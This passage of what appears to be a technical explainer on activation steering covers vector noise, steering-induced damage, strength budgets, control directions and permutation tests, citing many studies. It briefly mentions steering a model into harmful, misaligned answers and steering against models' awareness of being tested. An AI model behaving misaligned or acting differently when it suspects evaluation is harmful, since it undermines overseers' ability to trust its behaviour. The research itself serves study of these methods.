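The ablation columns count only what happens to the concept's own component. Ablation also removes everything else that lies along $\hat v$.

In the sampling example with 4,096 dimensions, $\tan\theta$ equals $\sqrt{512/n}$. The disturbance is therefore $2.3a$ with 100 texts per group, $0.72a$ with 1,000 and $0.23a$ with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many texts. Researchers who check the intervention by measuring along $\hat v$ won't notice this disturbance, because the amount along $\hat v$ falls by the full $\alpha$ however inaccurate $\hat v$ is.

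An experiment with noisy vectors fits this calculation. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) computed vectors from 1 to 89 contrasting pairs and added them to two Llama 3 models at a strength of 2, without rescaling them to length 1. An unscaled difference in means is $m v + e$. Its component along $v$ is about $m$ for any number of pairs, while the error $e$ shrinks with more pairs. Adding pairs therefore left the push along the concept about the same on average and mainly reduced the unwanted part. The table gives the change in percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

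| Pairs | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

Five pairs were enough to remove most of the damage. With more pairs, the larger model's loss stayed between 7% and 14%, so something other than sampling error probably caused the remaining damage. These results are for positive steering, but the same formulas apply to negative steering.

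The harm also depends on the error direction $w$, because disturbing some directions damages the model more than disturbing others. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) criticises many steering methods for implicitly treating all directions as equally harmful to disturb.

### Subtraction leaves the gap in place

The calculation above covers a single activation. Real texts contain different amounts of the concept, and a constant push can match only one of them. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, texts with the concept averaged 8 along $\hat v$ and texts without it averaged 3. Negative steering with a strength of 5 would move the first group to where the second used to be:

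| Text | Before | After subtracting 5 | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept very strong | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Typical with the concept | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical without the concept | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The two typical texts are still 5 apart, because subtraction shifted both equally. A probe at that layer can still separate them as well as before if its threshold is adjusted. Negative steering can still change behaviour, because later layers have fixed weights and thresholds. After the subtraction, a neuron that responds only above 6 would not respond to the typical text with the concept, but it would still respond to the very strong one. Moving that text down to 3 requires subtracting 9, which moves the typical text without the concept to −6.

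Undershooting may explain a weak result in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026). To make a small reasoning model check its answers from several perspectives less often, the researchers subtracted the SAE feature for that behavior at every generated token. The average number of such checks per response fell only from 13 to 9. Other directions in the model may also have contributed to the behavior.

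*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes overshooting in a model built so that each concept makes a known contribution to the score of every word. Subtracting a concept's contribution lowers the scores of words that express it. But the concept contributes negatively to the scores of some unrelated words, so subtracting that contribution raises their scores until they dominate the text. The researchers avoided this by subtracting only the positive contributions.

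Ablation sets the amount it removes from each input automatically, so there is no strength to tune. But it can damage the model by also removing the average amount, $\hat v\cdot\mu$, which was present when later layers were trained. This baseline can be much larger than the concept's own contribution. If $\mu$ has length 50 and a cosine of 0.2 with $\hat v$, ablation subtracts 10 from a typical text's activation along $\hat v$, twice the gap between the two groups. Mean ablation keeps the baseline.

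### From a large push to broken text

Training fits a model's later layers to the activations that ordinary text produces. Nothing in training determines what those layers do with an activation far outside that range.

Normalisation adds to the problem, because most current models apply it before each layer uses an activation. If the activation has length $L$ and the push is roughly perpendicular to it, rescaling shrinks everything the activation contained before by the factor

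$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2+\alpha^2}} .$$

This factor is 0.98 for a push 20% as long as the activation, 0.71 for one equally long and 0.32 for one three times as long. In the last case, the signal about the topic, the grammar and the user's request loses about two thirds of its strength. Negative steering has a milder effect at first if the activation already has a positive component $c$ along $\hat v$, because the push initially shortens the activation and makes it longer than it was only once $\alpha$ exceeds $2c$.

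Normalisation can't fully explain the damage, though, because *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that strong steering could damage models even when it kept every activation's length constant.

Later layers then work from a weaker, unfamiliar signal. Neurons can switch on or off at the wrong time, and attention heads can retrieve information from the wrong tokens. Errors also build up over long answers. If steering adds a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each token, about 95% of 300-token answers will contain at least one, compared with 1% of one-token answers. Because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, the model has to continue from its own mistake while steering is still applied.

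Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the loss of ability separately from the change in the concept. For each prompt they took two matched answers, $A_+$ with the concept and $A_-$ with its opposite, and computed

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_+)}{P(A_-)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_+)+P(A_-)}{1-P(A_+)-P(A_-)} .$$

Preference measures which of the two answers the model gives more probability. Utility falls when the model gives less probability to both, for example because it is more likely to write nonsense. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference changed linearly with steering strength at small strengths and then levelled off. Utility was highest near a strength of zero and fell as steering got stronger in either direction. Beyond a certain strength, stronger steering therefore adds little control over the concept.

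Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to activations leaving the region that training made familiar. Curves they fitted based on this idea explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. This is only limited support, because the utility curve has eight adjustable parameters and many smooth, hill-shaped curves would also fit well. The fit describes how ability declines but doesn't show that distance from familiar activations causes the decline.

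### How much damage have researchers measured?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the Gemma-2 benchmark on which difference-in-means steering fell far short of prompting, tested 14 steering strengths for each of 500 concepts. With every steering method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, it also produced more of the intended concept at first and then less. In the later layers, the concept score mostly kept rising. Even so, difference-in-means steering scored higher overall in the earlier layers, with 0.297 compared with 0.178 in the smaller model and 0.322 compared with 0.158 in the larger one.

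*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found the same rise and fall for personas and writing styles. Coherence and relevance kept dropping as steering strength increased, and approached zero at high strengths.

The range of useful steering strengths can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used difference-in-means vectors in the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B to make its answers harmful. At a strength of 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one met the paper's criterion for misalignment. Only 63 answers were coherent at a strength of 3, and only four at a strength of 5.

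A broader comparison than AxBench had similar results. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models and combined eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, fluency, bias and truthfulness. Side effects generally increased with the strength of the concept in the text. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did without causing more side effects.

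They also steered answers to unfamiliar prompts, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using the strength that had worked best in English. The numbers are changes in score, on scales from 0 to 2, for the 2-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Prompts | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompting | Other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
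| Difference in means | English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Difference in means | Other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The difference in means added the same amount of the concept in both cases but did more than twice the damage in the other languages. A steering strength that seems safe on one kind of text may therefore damage the model on another.

Weak steering sometimes makes a model slightly better at unrelated tasks. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) suggests that a weak vector might act as helpful noise. If so, reversing the vector's sign should help just as much, but when Yang and colleagues tried this, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. This suggests that the vectors overlapped with something useful for those tasks.

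### Does the sign matter?

The vectors $\alpha\hat v$ and $-\alpha\hat v$ have the same length, so any difference in damage must come from where the activation starts and how the model responds to a shift in each direction. If the prompt has made the concept strong, negative steering first moves the activation back towards its usual range. Even a small subtraction overshoots that range when the concept is absent.

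In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six character traits, including sycophancy, humour and a tendency to hallucinate. They used persona vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors for character traits that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. For all six traits in both models, strong negative steering made the answers less coherent, but positive steering did so at smaller strengths and more abruptly. This is likely because some of their prompts told the model to show the trait, which gave negative steering something to remove, while positive steering led to extreme personas the model would rarely produce.

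This collapse didn't show up in common benchmarks. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where free-form text had become incoherent. MMLU questions need only short answers, so errors have little chance to build up. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, didn't track coherence reliably either. In Qwen2.5-7B, positive and negative steering worsened perplexity about equally but reduced coherence by different amounts.

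Negative steering can also break a model before it has any measurable effect on the target behaviour. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) steered several models against sycophancy. Mistral 7B produced usable answers at every tested strength from −2.5 to 2.5, but none at −6. In Llama 3.1 8B, with one of the tested defences, sycophancy was lowest at −1.5, but the difference from no steering was within the margin of error. Other models tolerated larger strengths than Mistral did. Negative steering is therefore not safer in general, and a strength that is safe in one model may not be safe in another.

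### How far can researchers steer within a fixed budget?

One way to choose a steering strength is to set a limit on the damage it can do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used the largest positive or negative strength that kept incoherence at or below 10%. But a strength chosen this way may do more damage on new data than on the data used to choose it.

Raj tested how often such choices hold up, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. With seven behaviours and two signs, there were 56 combinations. The procedure had four steps:

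1. Choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, ignoring any damage.
2. At that layer, test four strengths for each sign and measure accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).
3. Choose the strength that changes the behaviour most while staying within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To count as within budget, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy change has to stay above the limit on all three benchmarks. If no strength qualifies, don't steer.
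4. Fix the choice and test it on new questions, both for the behaviour and for the three benchmarks.

A choice survived if the new data confirmed the change in behaviour and again kept all three benchmarks within the budget.

| Budget | Combinations with a usable strength | Survived on new data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

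On retesting, choices failed the benchmarks more often than they lost their behavioural effects. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 effects held up on new questions, but only 9 choices passed the benchmarks again. At 3 points, 48 of 55 effects held up and 44 choices passed the benchmarks. At 3 points, 12 of 14 choices survived in Qwen2.5, compared with 8 of 14 in Mistral.

A failed check means only that the data couldn't rule out a loss larger than the budget. This matters most when the budget is 1 point. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The true loss is zero, but the margin of error is about 1 point, so the interval would often include a loss of more than 1 point and the check would fail. Raj also warns that the strict confidence bounds may explain part of the low survival rate.

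The 3-point budget didn't prevent losses in other abilities. At the strengths chosen to meet it, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. The confidence interval was entirely below zero in only 14 of the 56 combinations and included zero in the other 42. Each test had only 64 questions, so one question was worth 1.6 points. All 56 combinations used the same questions, so the average is less certain than it would be with 56 independent results.

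Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by an average of 6.63%. It rose more with stronger pushes, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the increase in perplexity and the length of the push relative to the activation. The correlation was also positive within each model, ranging from 0.56 to 0.91, which is good evidence that the steering caused the damage.

Raj generated 288 sets of three answers, one each with negative, no and positive steering. In 12 sets, all from Llama 3.1, one answer was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. Seven of those answers were generated with negative steering and five with positive steering. The surviving effects carried over to free-form text better for sycophancy than for hallucination.

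Choosing the layer without regard to damage may make steering look more harmful than it has to be, since steering at another layer might have had a slightly smaller effect with much less damage. All four models are also small by current standards.

### Does the usable range shrink in larger models?

The 2026 blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering that is too weak has no lasting effect, because the model recovers, and steering that is too strong makes the model incoherent. If larger models recover better, there could eventually be no strength that works.

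This was tested on Gemma 3 models of different sizes by asking what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon, and the steering was meant to make the models say "owl". The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. Five simple programming questions measured the damage. Smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left most of their programming ability intact, but the largest ones became incoherent before they said "owl". Two more questions, about geography and planets, showed the same trend in the three smaller models.

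The test is very small, and the author presents it as a warning sign rather than a proof. The author chose false answers because steering against evaluation awareness also tries to make a model believe something false. However, the author concedes that a well-known fact may be harder to override than a vague suspicion of being tested, and suggests in the comments that larger models may store facts more redundantly across their layers. Critics replied that the post tested only the simplest kind of steering, and one reported no clear limit with a different method in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

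The vectors may also have been worse in the larger models. Each came from a single pair of words, and larger models have more dimensions. By the sampling formula, $\tan\theta$ grows with the square root of the number of dimensions if the concept is equally strong relative to the noise. The unwanted disturbance would then grow with model size even if larger models were no harder to steer with a good direction. The results of Hao and colleagues fit this explanation, since a vector from one pair lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by twice as much as the 8-billion-parameter model's.

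Their other results contradict the post. On multiple-choice questions like those used to compute the vectors, positive steering increased the intended behaviour up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one, and the maximum effect was the same in both. On new questions, the larger model's answers also stayed coherent at strengths that made the smaller one's incoherent. But the strengths multiply vectors of different lengths, so a strength of 6 in one model isn't necessarily a stronger push than 2 in the other. With 89 pairs and a strength of 2, the larger model lost 8.4% on MMLU while the smaller one gained 3.7%, which doesn't fit the idea that larger models are more robust. *Angular Steering*, a 2025 method that rotates activations, provides more contrary evidence. Its accuracy losses at some angles seem to come from interference between features, which affects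 smaller models more.

Evidence that larger models are harder to steer is also mixed. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that, for one safety behaviour, steering had less effect in larger models and negative steering worked better than positive steering.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recover from steering partway through an answer. They steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question, such as cooking terms when the question was about organising closets. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. The smaller models did this in less than 1% of their responses. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained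 such an interruption.

A rate of 3.8% is too low to make steering useless, although the count leaves out answers that return to the topic without an explicit correction. The restarts were mostly a reaction to the off-topic text already in the answer. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between the models.

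They also found that one strength doesn't suit every direction, even within a single model. At the same strength, some features produced gibberish and others had too little effect. A fair test of whether the usable range shrinks as models get larger would therefore compare equally accurate directions in models from the same family. It would also try a separate range of strengths for each direction, measured relative to the length of the activations.

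## Would any other direction have had the same effect?

The effect of steering or ablation can come from the chosen direction or simply from disturbing the model's activations. To separate the two, researchers repeat the intervention with control directions and compare the results. The conclusions they can draw depend on how closely the controls resemble the tested vector and how they match the strength of the interventions.

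### Four kinds of control

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to $\hat v$. If the random vector changes behaviour much less than $\hat v$ does, the length of the push alone can't explain the effect.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used random vectors as a control for steering truthfulness. They steered Qwen2-7B along a probe direction for correct answers and tested it on 617 questions about common misconceptions. Raising the steering strength from −5 to 5 lowered the error rate by 9.1 percentage points, while random vectors changed it by 0.8 points. A random vector made exactly perpendicular to the probe direction changed it by 0.3 points. This second control added little, because a random vector in that model is typically within about 1 degree of perpendicular already.

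Random vectors can have sizeable effects, though. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a probe to steer an OLMo model's stories towards or away from social events. At a strength of 16, steering away from social events lowered a measure of social content by 24.4 points, but a random vector also lowered it by 6.6 points. About a quarter of the apparent suppression would therefore have happened with the random vector too. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes how vectors aimed at harmless, unrelated goals can change safety behaviour, so claims about safety need the same check.

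A plain random vector is a weak control because most of it lies in directions along which activations hardly vary. A closer control is a random vector inside the subspace where activations vary most, or one drawn with the same covariance as real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposed controls of this kind after earlier studies had relied on plain random vectors. It also warned against using the direction from one activation to another as a control. That direction includes the negative of the starting activation, so moving along it also removes part of that activation. In 2026 Gao and colleagues tested the part of their steering vector that moved the model towards particular answer letters against ten covariance-matched vectors, and it had a larger effect than they did.

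Random SAE features can also serve as a baseline. If $\hat v$ has a stronger effect than they do, an arbitrary learned feature would not have had the same effect. McKenzie and colleagues found that features differ greatly in their effect at the same strength, so one or two would be a poor baseline. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) repeated its steering with randomly selected features 32 times in Gemma 2 2B to see how widely the success rates varied.

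The strictest of the four controls uses the same texts and calculation as $\hat v$. For each pair of texts, researchers swap the labels with probability 1/2, then compute the difference in means as usual.

| Control direction | What it shares with $\hat v$ | Explanation that a stronger effect of $\hat v$ rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | length | any push of this length would do |
| Random vector in the main subspace | the directions in which activations vary most | any push that resembles normal variation would do |
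| Random SAE features | directions learned from real activations | any learned feature would do |
| Label-flipped vector | the texts and the calculation | the texts and method would produce the effect with any labels |

### Why equal length is not equal dose

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the difference. If an intervention adds a small vector $\delta$ to the activation at a middle layer, the last layer's activation changes by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the layers in between.

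The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this moves the model's next-token probabilities. It is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so it has no first-order term. For small changes, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F\, \delta, \qquad F = J^\top H J .$$

The matrix $H$ is the covariance of the vectors that the last layer uses to score tokens, with each token weighted by its current predicted probability. Changing an activation along a direction therefore causes a large KL divergence if later layers amplify the change and it shifts the scores of likely tokens relative to each other.

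In GPT-2 small, the most sensitive direction was around ten million times as sensitive as the least sensitive one. The effective number of dimensions that mattered was between 2% and 17% of the total, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, it was below 0.2%, or about 8 of 4,096 dimensions, although this estimate comes from an approximation that kept only 50 dimensions.

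Suppose a model's predictions depend equally on 40 of 4,096 dimensions and not at all on the others. A random vector has only about 1% of its squared length in those 40 dimensions, so it causes about 1% of the KL divergence caused by a vector of the same length that lies entirely within them. The random vector would have to be ten times as long to disturb the predictions equally. A steering vector could therefore have much more effect than a random vector of equal length just because the random one has almost no effect.

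KL matching removes this advantage. For a push of strength $\alpha$ along $\hat v$, the KL divergence on unrelated text is

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac12 \alpha^2\, \hat v^\top F \hat v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\hat v^\top F \hat v}} .$$

If $g$ is the gradient of the behaviour score $s$, the push changes the score by about $\alpha\, g\cdot\hat v$. Substituting the strength gives

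$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{g\cdot\hat v}{\sqrt{\hat v^\top F \hat v}} .$$

When $\kappa$ is the same for every direction, the first-order effect of a direction depends only on how closely it aligns with the gradient, relative to how much it disturbs unrelated text.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used this formula to justify the controls in *STEERCHECK*. They tried different strengths for each direction, without computing $F$, until the average divergence over 16 tokens of unrelated text was between 0.09 and 0.11. In a choice between two tokens, changing the probability of one from 50% to about 71% gives a divergence of this size. They never looked at the behaviour score while setting the strengths, because choosing the strength that worked best for $\hat v$ would have given it an unfair advantage.

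The match holds only for the text, number of tokens and strength used to make it. A match measured over sixteen tokens would not reveal damage that builds up over a long answer. Luo and colleagues also found that the behavioural effect per unit of $\sqrt\kappa$ changed with the strength, so a comparison at one strength doesn't show what happens at another.

### How many controls are enough?

If $\hat v$ were no different from its controls, each of the $B + 1$ directions would be equally likely to have the largest effect. When $b$ of the $B$ controls have at least as much effect as $\hat v$, the p-value is

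$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1} .$$

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact for randomly shuffled labels, provided the shuffles all differ from each other and from the original labelling. Some software leaves out the added 1s and reports $b/B$. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), this understates the p-value by about $1/B$ and can give zero, which is impossible if the original labelling counts as one of the possible arrangements.

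The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(B+1)$, no matter how large the effect is. The last column shows this value multiplied by three, which is how Holm's correction adjusts the smallest of three p-values.

| Controls | Smallest p-value | Corrected for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
| 299 | 0.0033 | 0.010 |
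| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |

With ten control directions, the p-value can't get down to 0.05, even if $\hat v$ has a hundred times the effect of the control with the largest effect. That takes at least 19 controls. For three corrected comparisons at 0.01, researchers need $3/(B+1) \le 0.01$, where $B$ is the number of controls. This means 299 controls, or 300 if the p-value has to be strictly below 0.01. Luo and colleagues began with 100 controls, saw that no result could pass, and used 320 in the main test.

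*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives a real example of this calculation. The largest difference in any SAE feature's average response to two sets of texts was 31.55. When the researchers shuffled the labels 200 times, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, just under 0.005. Because each shuffle's result is also the largest difference across all features, the test accounts for the search through thousands of them.

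Testing more prompts doesn't make up for testing too few directions. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* compared steering with one random vector and found a difference with a corrected p-value below 0.001, so the result would probably hold for new stories. But one random vector gives almost no information about how others would behave. A test that compares directions can't give a p-value below 0.5 with only one control.

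When researchers have only a few control directions, they can assume that the control effects follow a normal distribution and measure how far the effect of $\hat v$ lies from the mean. The conclusion then depends on that assumption, which doesn't always hold.

### A test with 960 control directions

For the main test, Luo and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They measured the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer on 128 questions as the difference between its scores for the two options. The vector raised this preference by 4.23 on average. They then tested three families of 320 KL-matched controls each: random vectors, random combinations of the eight directions in which activations varied most, and label-flipped vectors.

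| Controls | 95th percentile of effects | Controls with at least as much effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 |
| Label-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 |

The researchers had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance. At that threshold, the vector beat the random and subspace controls but narrowly failed to beat the label-flipped ones. Holm's correction leaves the largest of the three p-values unchanged, so the p-value for the label-flipped comparison is 5/321, or about 0.016. If two label-flipped vectors had matched the effect instead of four, it would have been 3/321, or about 0.009, and the vector would have passed. It would also have passed at the more common threshold of 0.05.

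The full test had a second requirement, meant to catch vectors that help on average but backfire on some questions. It compared vectors by the seventh-lowest of their 128 individual effects. The steering vector scored −1.5 and failed against all three families. Luo and colleagues had not checked how good a vector would have to be to pass this requirement, so they don't treat the failure as evidence that the effect is unspecific.

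The random vectors raised the preference by 1.12 on average, which is 27% of the steering effect. A random vector is as likely as its exact opposite, so any effect that depends on the sign should cancel in this average. The remaining increase is an effect of the disturbance itself. It may have occurred because the noise weakened an existing preference for the sycophantic answer.

When the researchers reversed the steering vector, the preference fell by 3.90. The part of the steering effect that doesn't depend on the vector's sign is the average of 4.23 and −3.90, or only 0.17, so we can't conclude that 27% of the effect was generic.

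### Directions that are only partly aligned

Luo and colleagues could reconstruct every control exactly, so they could also compare each control's effect with its cosine similarity to the steering vector. The table groups controls from all three families by cosine similarity. The last row shows the steering vector itself.

| Average cosine | Directions | Average effect | Share of the steering effect |
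|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

The effect depends on direction, since vectors pointing the opposite way reversed it. But directions about 73 degrees away (a cosine of 0.3) still had 73% of the effect.

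KL matching may explain much of this. A control with cosine $c$ consists of a part along $\hat v$ and a perpendicular remainder. Suppose that, at equal length, a push along $\hat v$ causes $k$ times as much divergence on unrelated text as a push along the remainder. The control then needs a larger $\alpha$ to reach the same divergence. Ignoring interactions between the two parts, its push along $\hat v$, relative to that of the steering vector, is

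$$\frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{k c^2 + 1 - c^2}} .$$

With $k = 10$, the formula gives 71% at a cosine of 0.3, 87% at 0.49 and 95% at 0.69, close to the measured shares. However, nobody measured $k$. The formula also predicts −87% at a cosine of −0.49, where the measured share was −17%. The table mixes control families that differ in more than their cosine, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

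In a second, more direct test, Luo and colleagues built vectors with a known cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score and made the rest of each vector random. A vector with a cosine of 0.20 raised the preference by 4.27, although 96% of its squared length was random. The steering vector, whose cosine with the gradient was only 0.15, raised it slightly less. Even a vector with a cosine of 0.02 raised it by 1.70.

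*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for formality, politeness and sentiment. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed its effect by only 0.12 standard deviations on average in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model.

Many directions can therefore produce a strong effect, so a strong effect is little evidence of how large the angle error is. If effects fell off with angle from the true direction $v$ as they did from this steering vector, an estimate 73 degrees off would still have nearly three quarters of the full effect.

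### Why flipping labels leaves much of the direction in place

Label-flipped vectors can be very similar to the steering vector for which they serve as controls. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage. In the main test, a quarter of the label-flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector, and the four that matched its effect had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The cosines were spread almost evenly between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random vectors.

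It happens because random flips rarely balance exactly. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each pair's difference has a component of 3 along a shared direction and 4 in some random direction of its own. With the correct labels, the shared parts add up and the random parts mostly cancel, so the average has a component of 3 along the shared direction and about 0.4 elsewhere.

With random flips, a typical draw might keep 55 pairs and reverse 45. The shared component then shrinks from 3 to 0.3, but the rest still has a length of about 0.4. The flipped vector has a length of only 0.5, but its cosine with the shared direction is 0.6. Scaling it up to match the steering vector's length therefore restores much of the shared component that flipping was supposed to remove.

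More data doesn't help, because both components shrink at the same rate. With 10,000 pairs they would be 0.03 and 0.04, and the cosine would still be 0.6. In general, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i\,(d_i\cdot \hat v)}{\mathrm{rms}_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$ and rms is the root mean square, the square root of the average square. In the main test $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Luo and colleagues also simulated label-flipping for 21 combinations of layer and dataset in two related Qwen models. The standard deviation was between 0.44 and 0.92, and $A$ predicted it with a correlation of 0.98.

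A well-defined concept makes the problem worse. If every pair differed by the same vector, each label-flipped control would point exactly along $\hat v$ or exactly against it. About half the controls would then have the same steering effect as $\hat v$, so the p-value would be about 0.5 even for a perfect estimate.

The p-value is valid despite leakage, whatever the cosines are, provided that the two texts in each pair would be interchangeable if the labels had no bearing on the effect. But leakage makes the test less able to detect a real difference. A vector that beats label-flipped controls has passed a demanding test, but one that fails may have done so only because the controls were nearly identical to it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the p-value along with $A$ and the controls' cosines, both of which can be computed from the stored activations alone.

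Passing the label-flipping test doesn't rule out a confound either, because anything that differs systematically within the pairs flips along with the label. In the main dataset, every non-sycophantic answer began with "No" and every sycophantic one with "Yes", so label-flipping can't distinguish opposition to sycophancy from a preference for "No". That takes a different test, such as asking questions on which the user is right.

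Flipping exactly half the labels should reduce the leakage, since a component shared equally by all pairs then cancels. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped exactly eight labels in every block of 16 pairs and used 999 controls per family. Vectors for switching from English to French passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, including the requirement about the worst-affected questions. Vectors against toxic language passed only in DeepSeek. None of the three passes held up when the researchers allowed for the possibility that the labels were not quite interchangeable.

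Steering also has to work on new data. Luo and colleagues computed new vectors from some of the claims in a fact-checking collection and tested them on others. The average preference moved reliably in the intended direction in Qwen3-14B but not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and it moved the wrong way in Gemma-3-27B. No model passed the full test, and none reliably chose the right answer more often.

### Control averages can hide large effects

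Comparing the steering vector only with the average of its controls would miss most of these problems. Raj tested 20 control directions of each kind at each of the 109 settings in which steering had an average gain of 12.4 percentage points. For the KL-matched controls, Raj used 48 prompts about other behaviours and, in 94.7% of attempts, found a strength that brought the divergence within 10% of its target.

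| Control | Average gain (points) | Settings where steering exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.1 | 96.3% |
| Random, KL-matched | 0.3 | 84.4% |
| Label-flipped | 0.1 | 72.5% |

All three averages are close to zero, but the last column shows large differences between the controls. In 30 of the 109 settings, at least one of the 20 label-flipped vectors did as well as the steering vector or better. In Llama 3.1, this happened in 15 of 32 settings.

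Averaging hides this because a label-flipped vector is as likely to point with the steering vector as against it. If half the controls raised a behaviour by 12 points and half lowered it by 12, their average effect would be zero, yet the steering vector would be no stronger than half of them. Raj doesn't report the controls' cosines with the steering vector, but if they were spread as widely as in Luo and colleagues' main test, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of 20 was above 0.9.

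Raj's near-zero averages don't exclude a generic effect like the 27% in Qwen3-14B either. Raj counts a change as a gain if it goes in the intended direction, and the settings include both positive and negative steering. If steering in any direction made a model less sycophantic, the change would count as a gain when the goal was to reduce sycophancy and as a loss when the goal was to increase it, and the two would largely cancel. Reporting the controls separately for each sign would reveal such an effect.

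The results still support Raj's conclusion that the effects usually depend on the learned direction. Steering stood out even against label-flipped vectors in nearly three quarters of the settings. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive, not as formal significance tests, because each setting had only 20 controls.

### Does beating the controls make the direction the right one?

A steering vector that beats every random vector is better than directions nearly perpendicular to it at changing the measured score, but the score may reflect something other than the concept. For example, the answer-letter effect that Gao and colleagues found remained after they subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length.

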